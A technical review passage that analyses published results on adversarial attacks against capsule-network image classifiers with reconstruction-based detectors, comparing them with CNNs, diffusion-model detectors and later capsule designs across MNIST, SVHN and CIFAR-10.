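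Qin and colleagues also show SVHN images that R-PGD pushed towards "0" at the same bound, chosen at random from the attacks that succeeded and went undetected. Many of the images made against the capsule network look like 0s, while those made against the CNNs rarely do. This is a better comparison than the class pairs because random selection rules out cherry-picking and the attacker took the reconstruction error into account for all three networks. But the result isn't quantified, and the people judging the images knew which digit to look for.

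The explanation also differs between the 2019 paper and Qin's dissertation. The paper says that attacks on capsule networks come to resemble the target class, while the same passage in the dissertation says this of attacks that take the reconstruction error into account. The samples fit the paper's version better, since attacks on the CNNs that took the reconstruction error into account rarely produced a 0.

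### Asking people to read the digits

For the 2020 paper, Qin and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw one SVHN image at a time and had to label the digit it showed, from 0 to 9, or the one nearest the centre if there were several. They had no time limit and knew only that they were taking part in a research study.

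The images came at random from five sets:

- clean test images
- black-box PGD and CC-PGD attacks that fooled the capsule network and passed all three tests
- white-box attacks of the same kinds that did the same
- black-box PGD attacks that fooled an ordinary CNN
- white-box PGD attacks that fooled that CNN

All the attacks stayed within the bound of 16/255. The CNN had the same layers as the capsule classifier, except that a convolutional layer replaced the capsule layer. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images, giving 7,500 labels. The paper doesn't give the total number of participants.

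People assigned 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network to the target class, compared with 14.3% of those on the CNN. They assigned undetected white-box attacks on the capsule network to the target class less often than black-box ones, but the paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart.

The gap of 55 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. If the five sets were about the same size, each had about 300 images, and the sampling error on 69.7% is about five points either way. With only 100 usable images, it would be nine points. The gap is the best evidence for deflection because the participants did not know which digit the attacker wanted.

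The cause of the gap is less clear. The capsule images had passed a detector, and some came from an attack designed to pass it. The CNN had no detector, and its images came from ordinary PGD. The detector may have filtered out images that did not look like the target. If so, the 69.7% is a result of the whole system, and the capsule layer may have contributed little to it. Two more sets of images would have helped separate these causes: attacks that fooled the capsule network but were caught, and undetected attacks on a CNN with its own decoder.

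The black-box condition also selects images, because an attack made on a substitute model has to carry over to the real one, and most of those on SVHN didn't. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that attacks optimised against several ordinary networks at once can transfer to people. In its examples, a picture of a cat attacked to be classified as a dog looks more like a dog as more networks are used. Images that transfer between capsule networks may look like the target for the same reason, which would explain why black-box attacks were deflected more often than white-box ones. Qin and colleagues see the higher black-box figure as good news, because real attackers seldom have the model's parameters.

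### How much a bound of 16/255 allows

A change of 16 brightness levels out of 255 can be enough to replace a faint digit. Suppose a house number has a brightness of 120 on a wall of 100. The attacker can darken the old strokes to 104, brighten the wall to 104, and draw new strokes at 116. The old digit is gone, the new one stands out by 12 levels, and no pixel has changed by more than 16. The new digit can be more visible than what remains of the old one whenever the original contrast is below $2\epsilon$, which here is 32 levels, or an eighth of the full range. For the 2019 samples, where $\epsilon$ is 25/255, the limit is 50 levels.

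Qin concedes that the deflected images look very different from the originals, but says she compared the pixel values and confirmed that no change exceeds 16/255. Qin and colleagues also point out that earlier work typically uses the same bounds. Both replies are fair, and they show that on SVHN this bound doesn't ensure that people see the same digit before and after the attack, which is its purpose. But the bound can't fully explain the deflection, because attacks on the CNN were under the same bound and seldom produced images that looked like the target digit. Sorting the labelled images by their original contrast would show how much of the deflection comes from faint digits.

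Another complication with SVHN is that each image is a crop from a longer house number, so parts of neighbouring digits are often visible. If an attack blurred the central digit, a participant might label a neighbour instead. The neighbour would match a randomly chosen target only about one time in nine, so these labels probably caused disagreement between participants more often than false cases of deflection.

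### Networks without capsules that behave the same way

In 2019, Qin and colleagues concluded that the capsule network uses features closer to those that people use. This seems right in comparison with an ordinary CNN, but some networks without capsules, a decoder or a detector have the same property. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues studied adversarially trained CNNs, which learn from attacked images with their correct labels. A map of the pixels that most affect the loss looks like noise for an ordinary CNN, but follows the edges and shapes of the object for an adversarially trained one. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with a large bound, the resulting images looked like members of the wrong class.

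Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training, in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. In 2018, Schott and colleagues reported that most successful attacks on their generative MNIST classifier moved the image towards the point where people would also start to see the other digit.

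The same explanation covers all of these systems. If small, meaningless changes no longer work, a successful attack has to change what the picture shows. On SVHN, the 2020 capsule classifier doesn't fit this explanation on its own, because ordinary white-box PGD nearly always fooled it. The three detection tests removed most of the images that fooled it, which is another reason to credit the detector rather than the capsules.

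None of the three capsule papers compares its network with an adversarially trained one. Such a comparison should take into account that the capsule system trains without attacked images.

### How many undetected attacks remain adversarial

Taken at face value, the human study gives $q = 0.697$ for black-box attacks on SVHN, so 30.3% of the undetected ones remain adversarial. CC-PGD fooled the capsule network in 37.0% of black-box attempts, and its undetected rate can't be higher than that. If the 69.7% holds for CC-PGD alone, at most

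$$0.370 \times 0.303 = 0.112,$$

or about 11 in 100 black-box attempts, fooled the network, passed the detector and didn't look like the target. For ordinary PGD, with a success rate of 28.7%, the limit is about 9 in 100. The detector caught some of the successful attacks, so the true figures are lower.

The 30.3% is uncertain because Qin and colleagues appear to have calculated their percentages only from images on which all five people agreed. Suppose they agreed on 200 of 300 images. Then 139 were deflected, 61 were not, and 100 were disputed. The share that remains adversarial is 20% if every disputed image counts as deflected and 54% if none does. The paper's conclusion, however, says that people unanimously assigned 70% of the undetected black-box attacks to the target class. If that means 70% of all such attacks, the remaining 30% already includes the disputed images.

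For white-box attacks on SVHN, more than 30.3% of the undetected images remain on the same count, since fewer of them were deflected.

Qin and colleagues ran no human study on CIFAR-10, so there is no count of images resembling the target class to subtract from the 28.9% undetected rate for white-box CC-PGD at 8/255. They say that the attacked images don't reliably resemble the target class, although people would find them much harder to identify than clean ones. The deflected examples they print are one hand-picked image per class, made with a bound of 25/255, about three times the 8/255 used in their detection tests.

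On MNIST, 33.7% of targeted R-PGD attacks on the 2019 capsule network went undetected, and the resulting images probably still look like their original class. The attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so white strokes stay at or above 0.7, the black background stays at or below 0.3, and the original digit remains the most visible part of the image.

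## Applying the method to larger and more cluttered images

The networks in these experiments classified images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, most of them dominated by one digit or object. In 2019, Qin and colleagues doubted that their detector would work on ImageNet or on SUN, a large collection of scene photographs, because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity between complex photographs and because the decoder has to rebuild the whole image from a description of only one object in it.

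### Why Euclidean distance stops tracking resemblance

Take an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values between 0 and 1. It shows vertical stripes, each four pixels wide, alternating between dark grey (0.3) and light grey (0.7). Moving the pattern one pixel to the right changes one column in four, or 768 values, by 0.4 each. The distance between the two images is

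$$0.4 \times \sqrt{768} = 11.1,$$

although few people would notice the move. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image by only 1.7. So a decoder that drew the stripes perfectly, but one pixel too far to the right, would have an error more than six times as large as the perturbation.

A blank mid-grey image (0.5) differs from the stripes by 0.2 at every value, so its distance is also $0.2 \times \sqrt{3072} = 11.1$. If the decoder's stripes are two pixels out of place, their distance is 15.7, and the blank image counts as the better reconstruction.

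This also affects training, because the decoder learns by minimising the squared distance. Suppose the representation records that there are stripes but not where they start, so that all eight positions are equally likely. Sharp stripes in any one position have an average squared error of 246, while the blank image has 123. Training therefore moves the decoder's output towards grey, which is one reason why reconstructions of textured photographs are blurry.

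A photograph of fur or gravel is harder to reconstruct than a digit because it has thousands of edges, while a digit has few enough for a pose vector to record roughly where they are. Qin and colleagues thought that the distance between an image and its reconstruction roughly matched how similar the two looked in the four datasets they had tested. This overstates the match, since they also blamed the distance measure for the detector's failures on SVHN.

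### Rebuilding the background from a class capsule

A classifier should give the same answer for a horse on grass and a horse on sand, so the classification loss doesn't train the "horse" capsule to encode the background. The reconstruction loss does, but it has a small weight, and the capsule has only a few dimensions available for the background. The decoder will probably draw something like an average background. The reconstruction error on a clean photograph then depends mostly on how unusual its background is.

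The squared errors from separate parts of an image add, so an attack raises the total error by less when the background is also poorly reconstructed. Suppose the object contributes an error of 3 in a clean image and 7 in an attacked one, because the decoder reconstructs the wrong class. If the decoder reproduces the background exactly, the total rises from 3 to 7. If the background contributes 12 in both cases, the total rises only from $\sqrt{3^2 + 12^2} = 12.4$ to $\sqrt{7^2 + 12^2} = 13.9$.

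Clean errors also spread out, because some backgrounds are much harder to draw than others. Suppose that clean and attacked errors both follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above $\mu_c$ flags 5% of clean images, and the detector misses a share

$$\Phi\left(1.645 - \frac{\mu_a - \mu_c}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the attacks that fool the classifier, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With invented spreads, the figures are:

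| Images | Mean clean error | Mean attacked error | Standard deviation | Threshold | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain background | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Cluttered, equally hard backgrounds | 12.4 | 13.9 | 1 | 14.0 | 56% |
| Cluttered, varied backgrounds | 12.4 | 13.9 | 3 | 17.3 | 87% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the attacks, so in the last row the reconstructions hardly help.

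ImageNet would add a difficulty that Qin and colleagues don't mention, because many of its 1,000 classes look alike. The capsule for one breed of sled dog would probably reconstruct another breed fairly well, so even the object's part of the error might barely rise when an attack changes the prediction to a similar class. The local best test, which reconstructs the image from every class capsule, would also need 1,000 decoder passes per image instead of ten.

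### Better decoders and better distances

In 2019 Qin and colleagues tried a deeper decoder on CIFAR-10 to show that the method could handle more complex images. Their classifier got 92.2% of clean test images right, but that figure doesn't measure detection. Their plot of undetected rates, which doesn't state the values, shows a much higher rate for white-box R-PGD than for black-box R-PGD. Their 2020 system had background capsules and a larger decoder, but still missed 62% of the successful detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10.

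Vranay, Ruzmetov and Sinčák (2024), in *Interpretability Using Reconstruction of Capsule Networks*, measured how well capsule decoders reproduce clean CIFAR-10 images. They tried three decoders on an ordinary capsule network. One consisted of fully connected layers, one of convolutions that enlarge the image, and one added residual connections, which let data skip some of the layers. They also trained CVAECapOSR, which combines capsules with a variational autoencoder and a pretrained convolutional network. Besides the squared error, they reported structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. The distances in this table follow from their mean squared errors, for pixel values from 0 to 1:

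| Decoder | Mean squared error | Equivalent distance | SSIM | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.0375 | 10.7 | 0.27 | 71.4% |
| Convolutional | 0.0383 | 10.8 | 0.29 | 71.7% |
| Residual | 0.0330 | 10.1 | 0.40 | 71.7% |
| CVAECapOSR | 0.0273 | 9.2 | 0.26 | 87.4% |

Even the best decoder reconstructs a typical clean image with an error of about 9, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a size of at most 1.7. An attack can raise the error by more than the size of its perturbation because it also changes the reconstruction. But if the clean reconstruction is already blurry, replacing it with a blurry image of another class may not raise the error much.

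CVAECapOSR has the smallest squared error but the worst structural similarity, so the best decoder depends on the measure. It also has connections that carry detail from the classifier's early layers straight to the decoder. Vranay and colleagues warn that these connections make the reconstructions harder to interpret. Like background capsules, they could let the decoder redraw the original object whatever class the network predicts. Adding background capsules lowered the squared error, while accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 88.2%. Vranay and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks on any of these systems.

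The residual decoder's mean squared error on brain scans was 0.0109, a third of its value on CIFAR-10. The scans have a higher resolution than CIFAR-10 images but usually a plain dark background. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that clutter is a bigger problem than image size.

The original 2017 decoder scales poorly to large images because its last layer connects each of 1,024 units to every output value. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values across three color channels, so that layer would need about 154 million weights. Convolutional decoders avoid this by reusing small filters across the image.

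Qin and colleagues suggested replacing Euclidean distance with a better measure of similarity, but didn't try one. A common choice is LPIPS, which runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations instead of the pixels. Two copies of a striped image, one shifted by a pixel, should then count as similar. The decoder would also have to be trained with the new distance, or it would keep producing grey blurs. Using LPIPS would also give the attacker another neural network to fool.

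A stronger generative decoder could produce sharp images, but sharpness alone would make the Euclidean test worse. In the stripes example, sharp stripes in a guessed position had twice the squared error of blank grey. A decoder that invents a convincing meadow behind a horse standing on sand has the same problem. LPIPS would assign a low distance to small shifts, but probably not to the wrong background. A generative decoder therefore needs information about the background from somewhere other than the class capsule.

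### How far capsule networks have scaled

The detector also needs a capsule classifier that works on large photographs, which has proved difficult to build. In the 2017 network for MNIST, the matrices that turn primary capsules into votes contain about 1.5 million weights for ten classes. For 1,000 classes they would contain 147 million, even if larger images didn't require more primary capsules.

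According to *DeepCaps* (2019), adding more capsule layers is difficult because dynamic routing requires a great deal of computation and because the middle layers learn poorly when fully connected capsule layers are stacked. To address these problems, *DeepCaps* routes votes only within local areas and adds connections that skip layers. In *Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections*, Gugglberger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021) noted that most capsule networks still had only two or three capsule layers, and found that deeper ones performed better with residual connections.

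Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, were more pessimistic. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60.07% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. To find out why capsule networks lagged, they trained 121 capsule architectures on distorted digits and CIFAR-10. In one design with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, all 16 were still active in the first layer after training, but on average only 5.9 were active in the fourth. They blame vanishing gradients, where the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers, so some capsules receive too little to learn anything. Routing in the middle layers was also almost static, with each capsule sending its output to nearly the same place regardless of the image.

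Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that it is most likely impossible to scale capsule networks "beyond toy examples". Their experiments support this for the 2017 design, but are weaker evidence against later designs because those change the routing or the connections between layers. A later design with a different routing method achieved the 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, so later designs can run on large photographs, though far less accurately than the best networks without capsules.

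A recent example is *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025), which builds capsules from features at three scales and routes them in a single pass. It reduced the number of primary capsules from 1,152 to 84 and reached 92.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 93.30% with smaller patches. Both are less than one percentage point above the 92.6% of Qin and colleagues' 2020 network. CIFAR-10 was the hardest dataset Hu, Han and colleagues tried. They left out the reconstruction loss because it hardly improved the classifier, so MSPCaps would need a decoder before it could detect adversarial images by reconstruction.

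*Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) keeps the decoder and uses larger photographs, some showing several kinds of fruit. Its dataset with the most classes, 81, shows fruit cut out against a white background, which removes the problem of cluttered backgrounds. The photographs taken in the wild cover 19 classes. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsule networks because they work especially well on small datasets. There seems to be no capsule result on ImageNet from 2025 or 2026, though it is hard to be sure.

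### Detectors that reconstruct with diffusion models

Diffusion models can reconstruct large photographs without capsules. They are trained to remove noise from images step by step, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. Nie and colleagues used one in 2022 to purify adversarial images. Their method adds some noise to the input, then uses the model to remove that noise and to try to remove the perturbation with it. The cleaned image then goes to the classifier.

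To detect adversarial images this way, a system can compare the input with the cleaned version, much as MagNet did with its autoencoder. A large difference or a change of label suggests an attack. The background causes less trouble because the noisy image still contains most of it. But, as with MagNet, the reconstruction doesn't depend on the predicted class, so only comparing the labels tests the prediction.

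Detectors of generated images look for a small reconstruction error, not a large one, because a small error suggests that an image is synthetic. A diffusion model reproduces its own images, and those of similar models, more accurately than it reproduces real photographs, which contain detail it can't recreate.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three detectors of this kind:

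- DIRE runs the diffusion process backwards to turn the image into noise, regenerates the image, and gives the pixel differences to a trained classifier.
- LaRE² compresses the image, adds noise once, and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. Its classifier receives this error together with the image.
- AEROBLADE skips the diffusion process. It passes the image through the autoencoder that some diffusion models use for compression, and compares the LPIPS distance between input and output with a threshold.

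The experiment used three detectors and four image generators, with a version of each detector for each generator, making 12 in total. Each test set had 5,000 real ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated images. The white-box attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps with a bound of 8/255. Attacking DIRE required computing gradients through many diffusion steps, using a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. A long reconstruction process therefore gives a detector little protection against gradient attacks.

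Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 detectors, so they labelled almost every real photograph as generated and almost every generated image as real. Hiding a generated image from AEROBLADE is easier, because the attacker only has to increase the reconstruction error, which has no upper limit. To make a real photograph look generated, the attacker has to reduce the error. This second task is closer to attacking a capsule detector, and it also succeeded against AEROBLADE, but there the attacker didn't have to fool an image classifier as well. The result makes perceptual distances look less promising as a remedy, because AEROBLADE uses one.

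The attacks also transferred between detectors that used different methods. When Jiang and colleagues made the images on one detector and tested them on another, average accuracy was between 49% and 52% across all combinations of training generators. Random noise of the same maximum size did much less damage in some cases. With noise added to images from the generator FLUX, DIRE was still about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75%.

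Jiang and colleagues found that the attacked detectors tended to put every image in the same category, which gives exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. The 50% therefore does not mean that half of the generated images got through. On images of pure noise, AEROBLADE labeled every image real, while DIRE trained on the generator ADM labeled every image generated. Average accuracy does not distinguish between these failures, although only a detector that labels everything real helps someone pass off generated images as photographs.

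Purifying the images first didn't help. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. Purification also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because the diffusion model removed the small differences that the detectors rely on.

Jiang and colleagues trace the weakness to the size of those differences. They measure how far an attack changes the detector's reconstruction features $\phi(x)$, relative to their original size:

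$$\rho(x) = \frac{\lVert \phi(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - \phi(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the error map by nearly as much as the total error in it. Capsule decoders have the opposite problem on photographs, because their reconstruction errors on clean images are so large that an attack barely changes them.

Adversarial training failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack stayed between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE² did better, with 23% to 39% on three generators and 90.3% on FLUX. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to LaRE²'s lower $\rho$. But the LaRE² classifier also receives the image itself, so some of that resistance may not come from reconstruction.

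## How much the result depends on the classifier's architecture

In most tests, the capsule network of Qin and colleagues had a lower undetected rate than their two CNNs. Its decoder may reveal more attacks, or its classifier may be harder to fool. If the advantage comes from the classifier, adding the same kind of decoder to another network won't reproduce it.

### Separating the classifier from the detector

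Dividing the undetected rate $R$ by the success rate $S$ gives the share $M$ of successful attacks that the detector misses. Qin and colleagues publish $R$ and $S$ but not $M$. For R-PGD, their detector-aware attack, the division gives these values of $M$, in per cent:

| Dataset | Goal | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Targeted | 66.5 | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| MNIST | Untargeted | 43.0 | 88.2 | 74.1 |
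| Fashion-MNIST | Targeted | 55.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untargeted | 88.9 | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| SVHN | Targeted | 96.6 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | Untargeted | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

To see what this means for targeted attacks, suppose that R-PGD had fooled CapsNet as often as it fooled CNN+CR, while CapsNet's detector still missed the same share of the successes. The middle column gives the undetected rate that would follow, between the two published rates:

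| Dataset | CapsNet | CapsNet with CNN+CR's success rate | CNN+CR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 33.7% | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29.8% | 43.3% | 72.0% |
| SVHN | 79.2% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

The higher success rate alone accounts for 31.8 of the 34.4 percentage points between the two networks on MNIST, and 16.4 of 18.7 on SVHN. Most of the capsule network's advantage on these datasets therefore comes from attacks that fail to fool it. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate accounts for only 13.5 of 42.2 points. Changing $M$ before $S$ would attribute 22.5 points to the classifier, so its share of the advantage on that dataset is between about a third and a half.

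This calculation treats $S$ and $M$ as separate, but an attacker can trade one for the other. On MNIST, many attacks on CapsNet failed because they also had to keep the reconstruction error low, so the calculation probably attributes some of the decoder's effect to the classifier. This doesn't apply to Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where ordinary PGD was already less successful against CapsNet than against CNN+CR, by 34 and 15 points respectively.

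Untargeted attacks on MNIST give the opposite result. If attacks succeeded as often against CapsNet as against CNN+CR, CapsNet's undetected rate would rise only from 37.9% to 42.8%, far below CNN+CR's 87.7%. The reconstructions therefore account for nearly all of CapsNet's advantage here. This is the best evidence that a capsule decoder detects more attacks than a CNN's decoder does.

### What class conditioning adds

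CNN+CR, which has a masked decoder, had a lower undetected rate than CNN+R against targeted R-PGD attacks on all three datasets. Qin and colleagues conclude from this that information about the predicted class makes the system more robust.

Judging by $M$, masking hardly improved detection. It lowered the missed share by 5.5 points on MNIST and by about one point on the other two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the undetected rate was 72.0% for CNN+CR and 88.4% for CNN+R, mostly because attacks fooled CNN+CR less often. If attacks had fooled CNN+CR as often as they fooled CNN+R, its undetected rate would have been 87.2%, so better detection explains only 1.2 of the 16.4 points.

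Masking can change what a classifier learns, although it doesn't change how the trained classifier computes its answer. During training, the reconstruction loss in CNN+CR adjusts only the units of the correct class, while in CNN+R it adjusts the whole layer. The two classifiers do seem to differ, since ordinary targeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST fooled CNN+CR 89% of the time and CNN+R 98% of the time. But with only one published figure for each network, the difference could also be due to chance variation in training.

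When Qin and colleagues compared capsule decoders on CIFAR-10, the DeepCaps version, which receives only the winning capsule's vector, did slightly worse than the masked version but better than the unmasked one.

It is unclear how much class information the DeepCaps decoder receives. The paper's text describes this information as more explicit, but the caption of the plot with these results calls the decoder "class-independent". The caption seems more accurate, because without the zeros of a masked list the decoder has to infer the class from the numbers themselves. If the rest of the network was the same, the ranking suggests that most of the benefit comes from hiding the losing capsules and a little from giving each class its own decoder weights. But the paper doesn't list attack success rates for these networks, so masking may again have made the classifier harder to fool without improving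 detection much.

### Whether capsule classifiers are really harder to fool

The lower success rates against capsule networks show real resistance only if the attacks didn't simply get stuck.

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, ran four attacks on capsule networks trained on several datasets. They concluded that capsule networks are as easy to fool as CNNs, in both white-box and black-box attacks. Qin and colleagues accept that the robustness Hinton and colleagues reported in 2018 doesn't hold for every attack. In their own experiments, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack fooled CapsNet at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. CapsNet resisted targeted attacks only when the attacker had to stay within a fixed bound.

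In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu and colleagues tested whether that resistance survives an attack made for capsule networks. They compared ResNet18, a widely used CNN, with a capsule network that uses ResNet18's layers to produce its primary capsules. On clean CIFAR-10 images the two were about equally accurate, at 92.2% and 92.8%. Under attack, they measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly:

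| Dataset | ResNet18, ordinary PGD | Capsule network, ordinary PGD | Capsule network, capsule-specific PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% |
| SVHN | 0.06% | 34.8% | 8.1% |

The capsule-specific attack removed about three quarters of the remaining robust accuracy on both datasets, with perturbations of almost the same average Euclidean size as those from ordinary PGD. The capsule network was still a little harder to fool than ResNet18, but Gu and colleagues consider it too early to call capsule networks more robust. Their capsule network has more parameters than ResNet18, and they expect stronger attacks to lower its accuracy further.

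One conjecture is that routing hides the gradients that an attacker follows, but this can't explain every case. The 2020 capsule network uses a single round of routing, which never reweights the votes, yet PGD fooled it in only 49.3% of attempts on CIFAR-10.

Black-box results also look weaker once the attacker can choose the substitute. The low rates that Qin and colleagues found on MNIST were for images made on another capsule network, but Michels and colleagues found that adversarial images do transfer between capsule networks and CNNs. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues measured how often PGD images made on different networks fooled their capsule network:

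| Network used to make the images | Success against the capsule network |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 97.5% |
| VGG19 | 80.4% |
| Capsule network, ordinary PGD | 46.4% |
| Capsule network, capsule-specific PGD | 55.3% |

The figure for ResNet18 is high partly because the capsule network contains ResNet18's layers, as Gu and colleagues point out. But images made on VGG19, a different CNN, also fooled the capsule network more often than they fooled ResNet18 (71.8%). An attacker without access to the target capsule network may therefore do better by making images on an ordinary CNN than on another capsule network. This doesn't refute the low MNIST rates, because the datasets and bounds differ, but it makes those rates poor evidence of general resistance to black-box attacks. Nobody has measured how many images made on CNNs a reconstruction detector would catch.

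### The same attack against the detector

Gu and colleagues also rebuilt the 2019 reconstruction detector and combined their attack with the step that lowers the reconstruction error. The attacks were untargeted, and the threshold allowed 5% false positives. Each cell gives the success rate, the undetected rate and, by division, the share of successful attacks that the detector missed, in per cent:

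| Dataset | Ordinary detector-aware PGD | Capsule-specific detector-aware PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 77.2 / 57.8 / 75 | 93.4 / 67.1 / 72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7 / 78.2 / 87 | 95.6 / 86.1 / 90 |
| SVHN | 97.8 / 94.7 / 97 | 100 / 96.8 / 97 |

The capsule-specific attack raised the capsule network's undetected rate on all three datasets but hardly changed the missed share. Nearly all of the attacker's gain came from fooling the classifier more often, so the undetected rate under ordinary PGD had been low partly because PGD was failing to find images that fooled the classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate rose from 78.2% under ordinary PGD to 86.1% under the capsule-specific attack, which moved it from better to worse than CNN+CR, at 81.2%.

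Some of the other numbers differ a lot between the two studies. Qin and colleagues found that ordinary untargeted PGD never got past the capsule detector on MNIST, while Gu and colleagues found that it did in 33.1% of cases. Gu and colleagues' attack fooled the classifier less often (77.9% against 99%), so its perturbations may have been smaller, which would also make them harder to detect. This fits the suspicion that the perfect scores on MNIST were partly due to heavy noise.

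On Fashion-MNIST, CapsNet did worse than both CNNs against ordinary untargeted PGD in the 2019 tests. In the later tests it did better than both, with an undetected rate of 51.4% compared with 67.9% for CNN+CR and 75.7% for CNN+R. CapsNet's rate hardly changed between the two groups' tests, but the CNNs' rates more than doubled, so a comparison between architectures depends on how each group builds and trains its CNNs. The later figures also call for some caution, because one SVHN entry gives an undetected rate of 90.8% and a success rate of 90.6%, and the undetected rate cannot be higher than the success rate.

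Training on attacked images removes most of the capsule network's remaining lead. After such training, ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 43.9% on CIFAR-10, and the capsule network had 43.7% under the capsule-specific attack. On SVHN, ResNet18 led by 36.1% to 30.4%. Adding images from the capsule-specific attack to the training data raised the capsule network's accuracy to 44.1% on CIFAR-10 and 34.9% on SVHN.

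### Rankings that change with the dataset

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, compared four networks without any detector: the 2017 capsule network, the deeper DeepCaps, a CNN with the same depth as DeepCaps, and ResNet20. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. These are the accuracies of the two deeper designs under PGD, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

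| Dataset | Bound | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

DeepCaps did better than ResNet20 on the photographs but far worse on the digits. Marchisio and colleagues take this to mean that capsules generalise better on complex images. They may be right, since DeepCaps also did better than the CNN of equal depth on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. But the perturbation bound on CIFAR-10 is only about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255. They also trained the capsule networks with a reconstruction loss and the CNNs without one, and used no attack designed for capsule networks.

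Marchisio and colleagues' results with the Carlini-Wagner attack are harder to trust. On CIFAR-10, fooling DeepCaps took an average perturbation of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for the CNN and 0.12 for ResNet20. On MNIST, the attack failed on 13.2% of images against DeepCaps and never failed against the two CNNs. But they allowed the attack at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, whereas Qin and colleagues ran 1,000. A search this short may stop long before it finds the smallest perturbation, which would make a network that merely slows the search look robust.

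The ranking also changes when the attack is an adversarial patch, a visible, sticker-like area that covers part of the image. The attacker designs a single patch to work on many images. In *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) reasoned that changes people can easily see should also be easier for a detector to catch. They added decoders to a version of AlexNet, an early deep CNN, and to two capsule networks that use the EM routing of 2018. The first capsule network follows the 2018 design, and the second, "improved" one also switches off random capsules during training and adds a learned offset to each vote.

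The patches covered 40% of the image, because smaller ones rarely worked. For the detector-aware version, Deng and colleagues added the reconstruction error to the attacker's objective, tried 14 weights for it, and reported the one that got the most images past each system. The cells give the success rate, the undetected rate and, again by division, the missed share, in per cent:

| Dataset | CNN | CapsNet | Improved CapsNet |
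| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 3.5 / 2.6 / 75 | 12.2 / 10.6 / 87 | 14.2 / 9.8 / 69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9 / 35.6 / 79 | 56.8 / 47.2 / 83 | 36.5 / 29.4 / 81 |

The CNN had by far the lowest undetected rate on SVHN, and the improved capsule network had the lowest on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, all three detectors missed about four fifths of the successful patches, so the ranking reflects how often a patch fooled each classifier. On SVHN, the improved capsule network's detector was the best, but its classifier was the easiest to fool.

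The patches almost never worked on MNIST. The best one both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on roughly 20 of 9,000 digits with the CNN and about 50 with the first capsule network. But of the patched digits that fooled the classifier, the CNN's detector missed 87%, while the capsule network's detector missed only 22%. As with untargeted R-PGD, the capsule decoder's clearest advantage is on plain handwritten digits.

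Deng and colleagues did not compare the architectures on equal terms. The CNN classified 80.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, the first capsule network 68.0% and the improved one 76.2%. They stopped training the capsule networks after five days, even if accuracy was still rising. They enlarged the CNN's inputs to 224 by 224 pixels, so its decoder had to reproduce 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for the capsule networks. They also used the test images both to set the detection thresholds and to optimise the patches.

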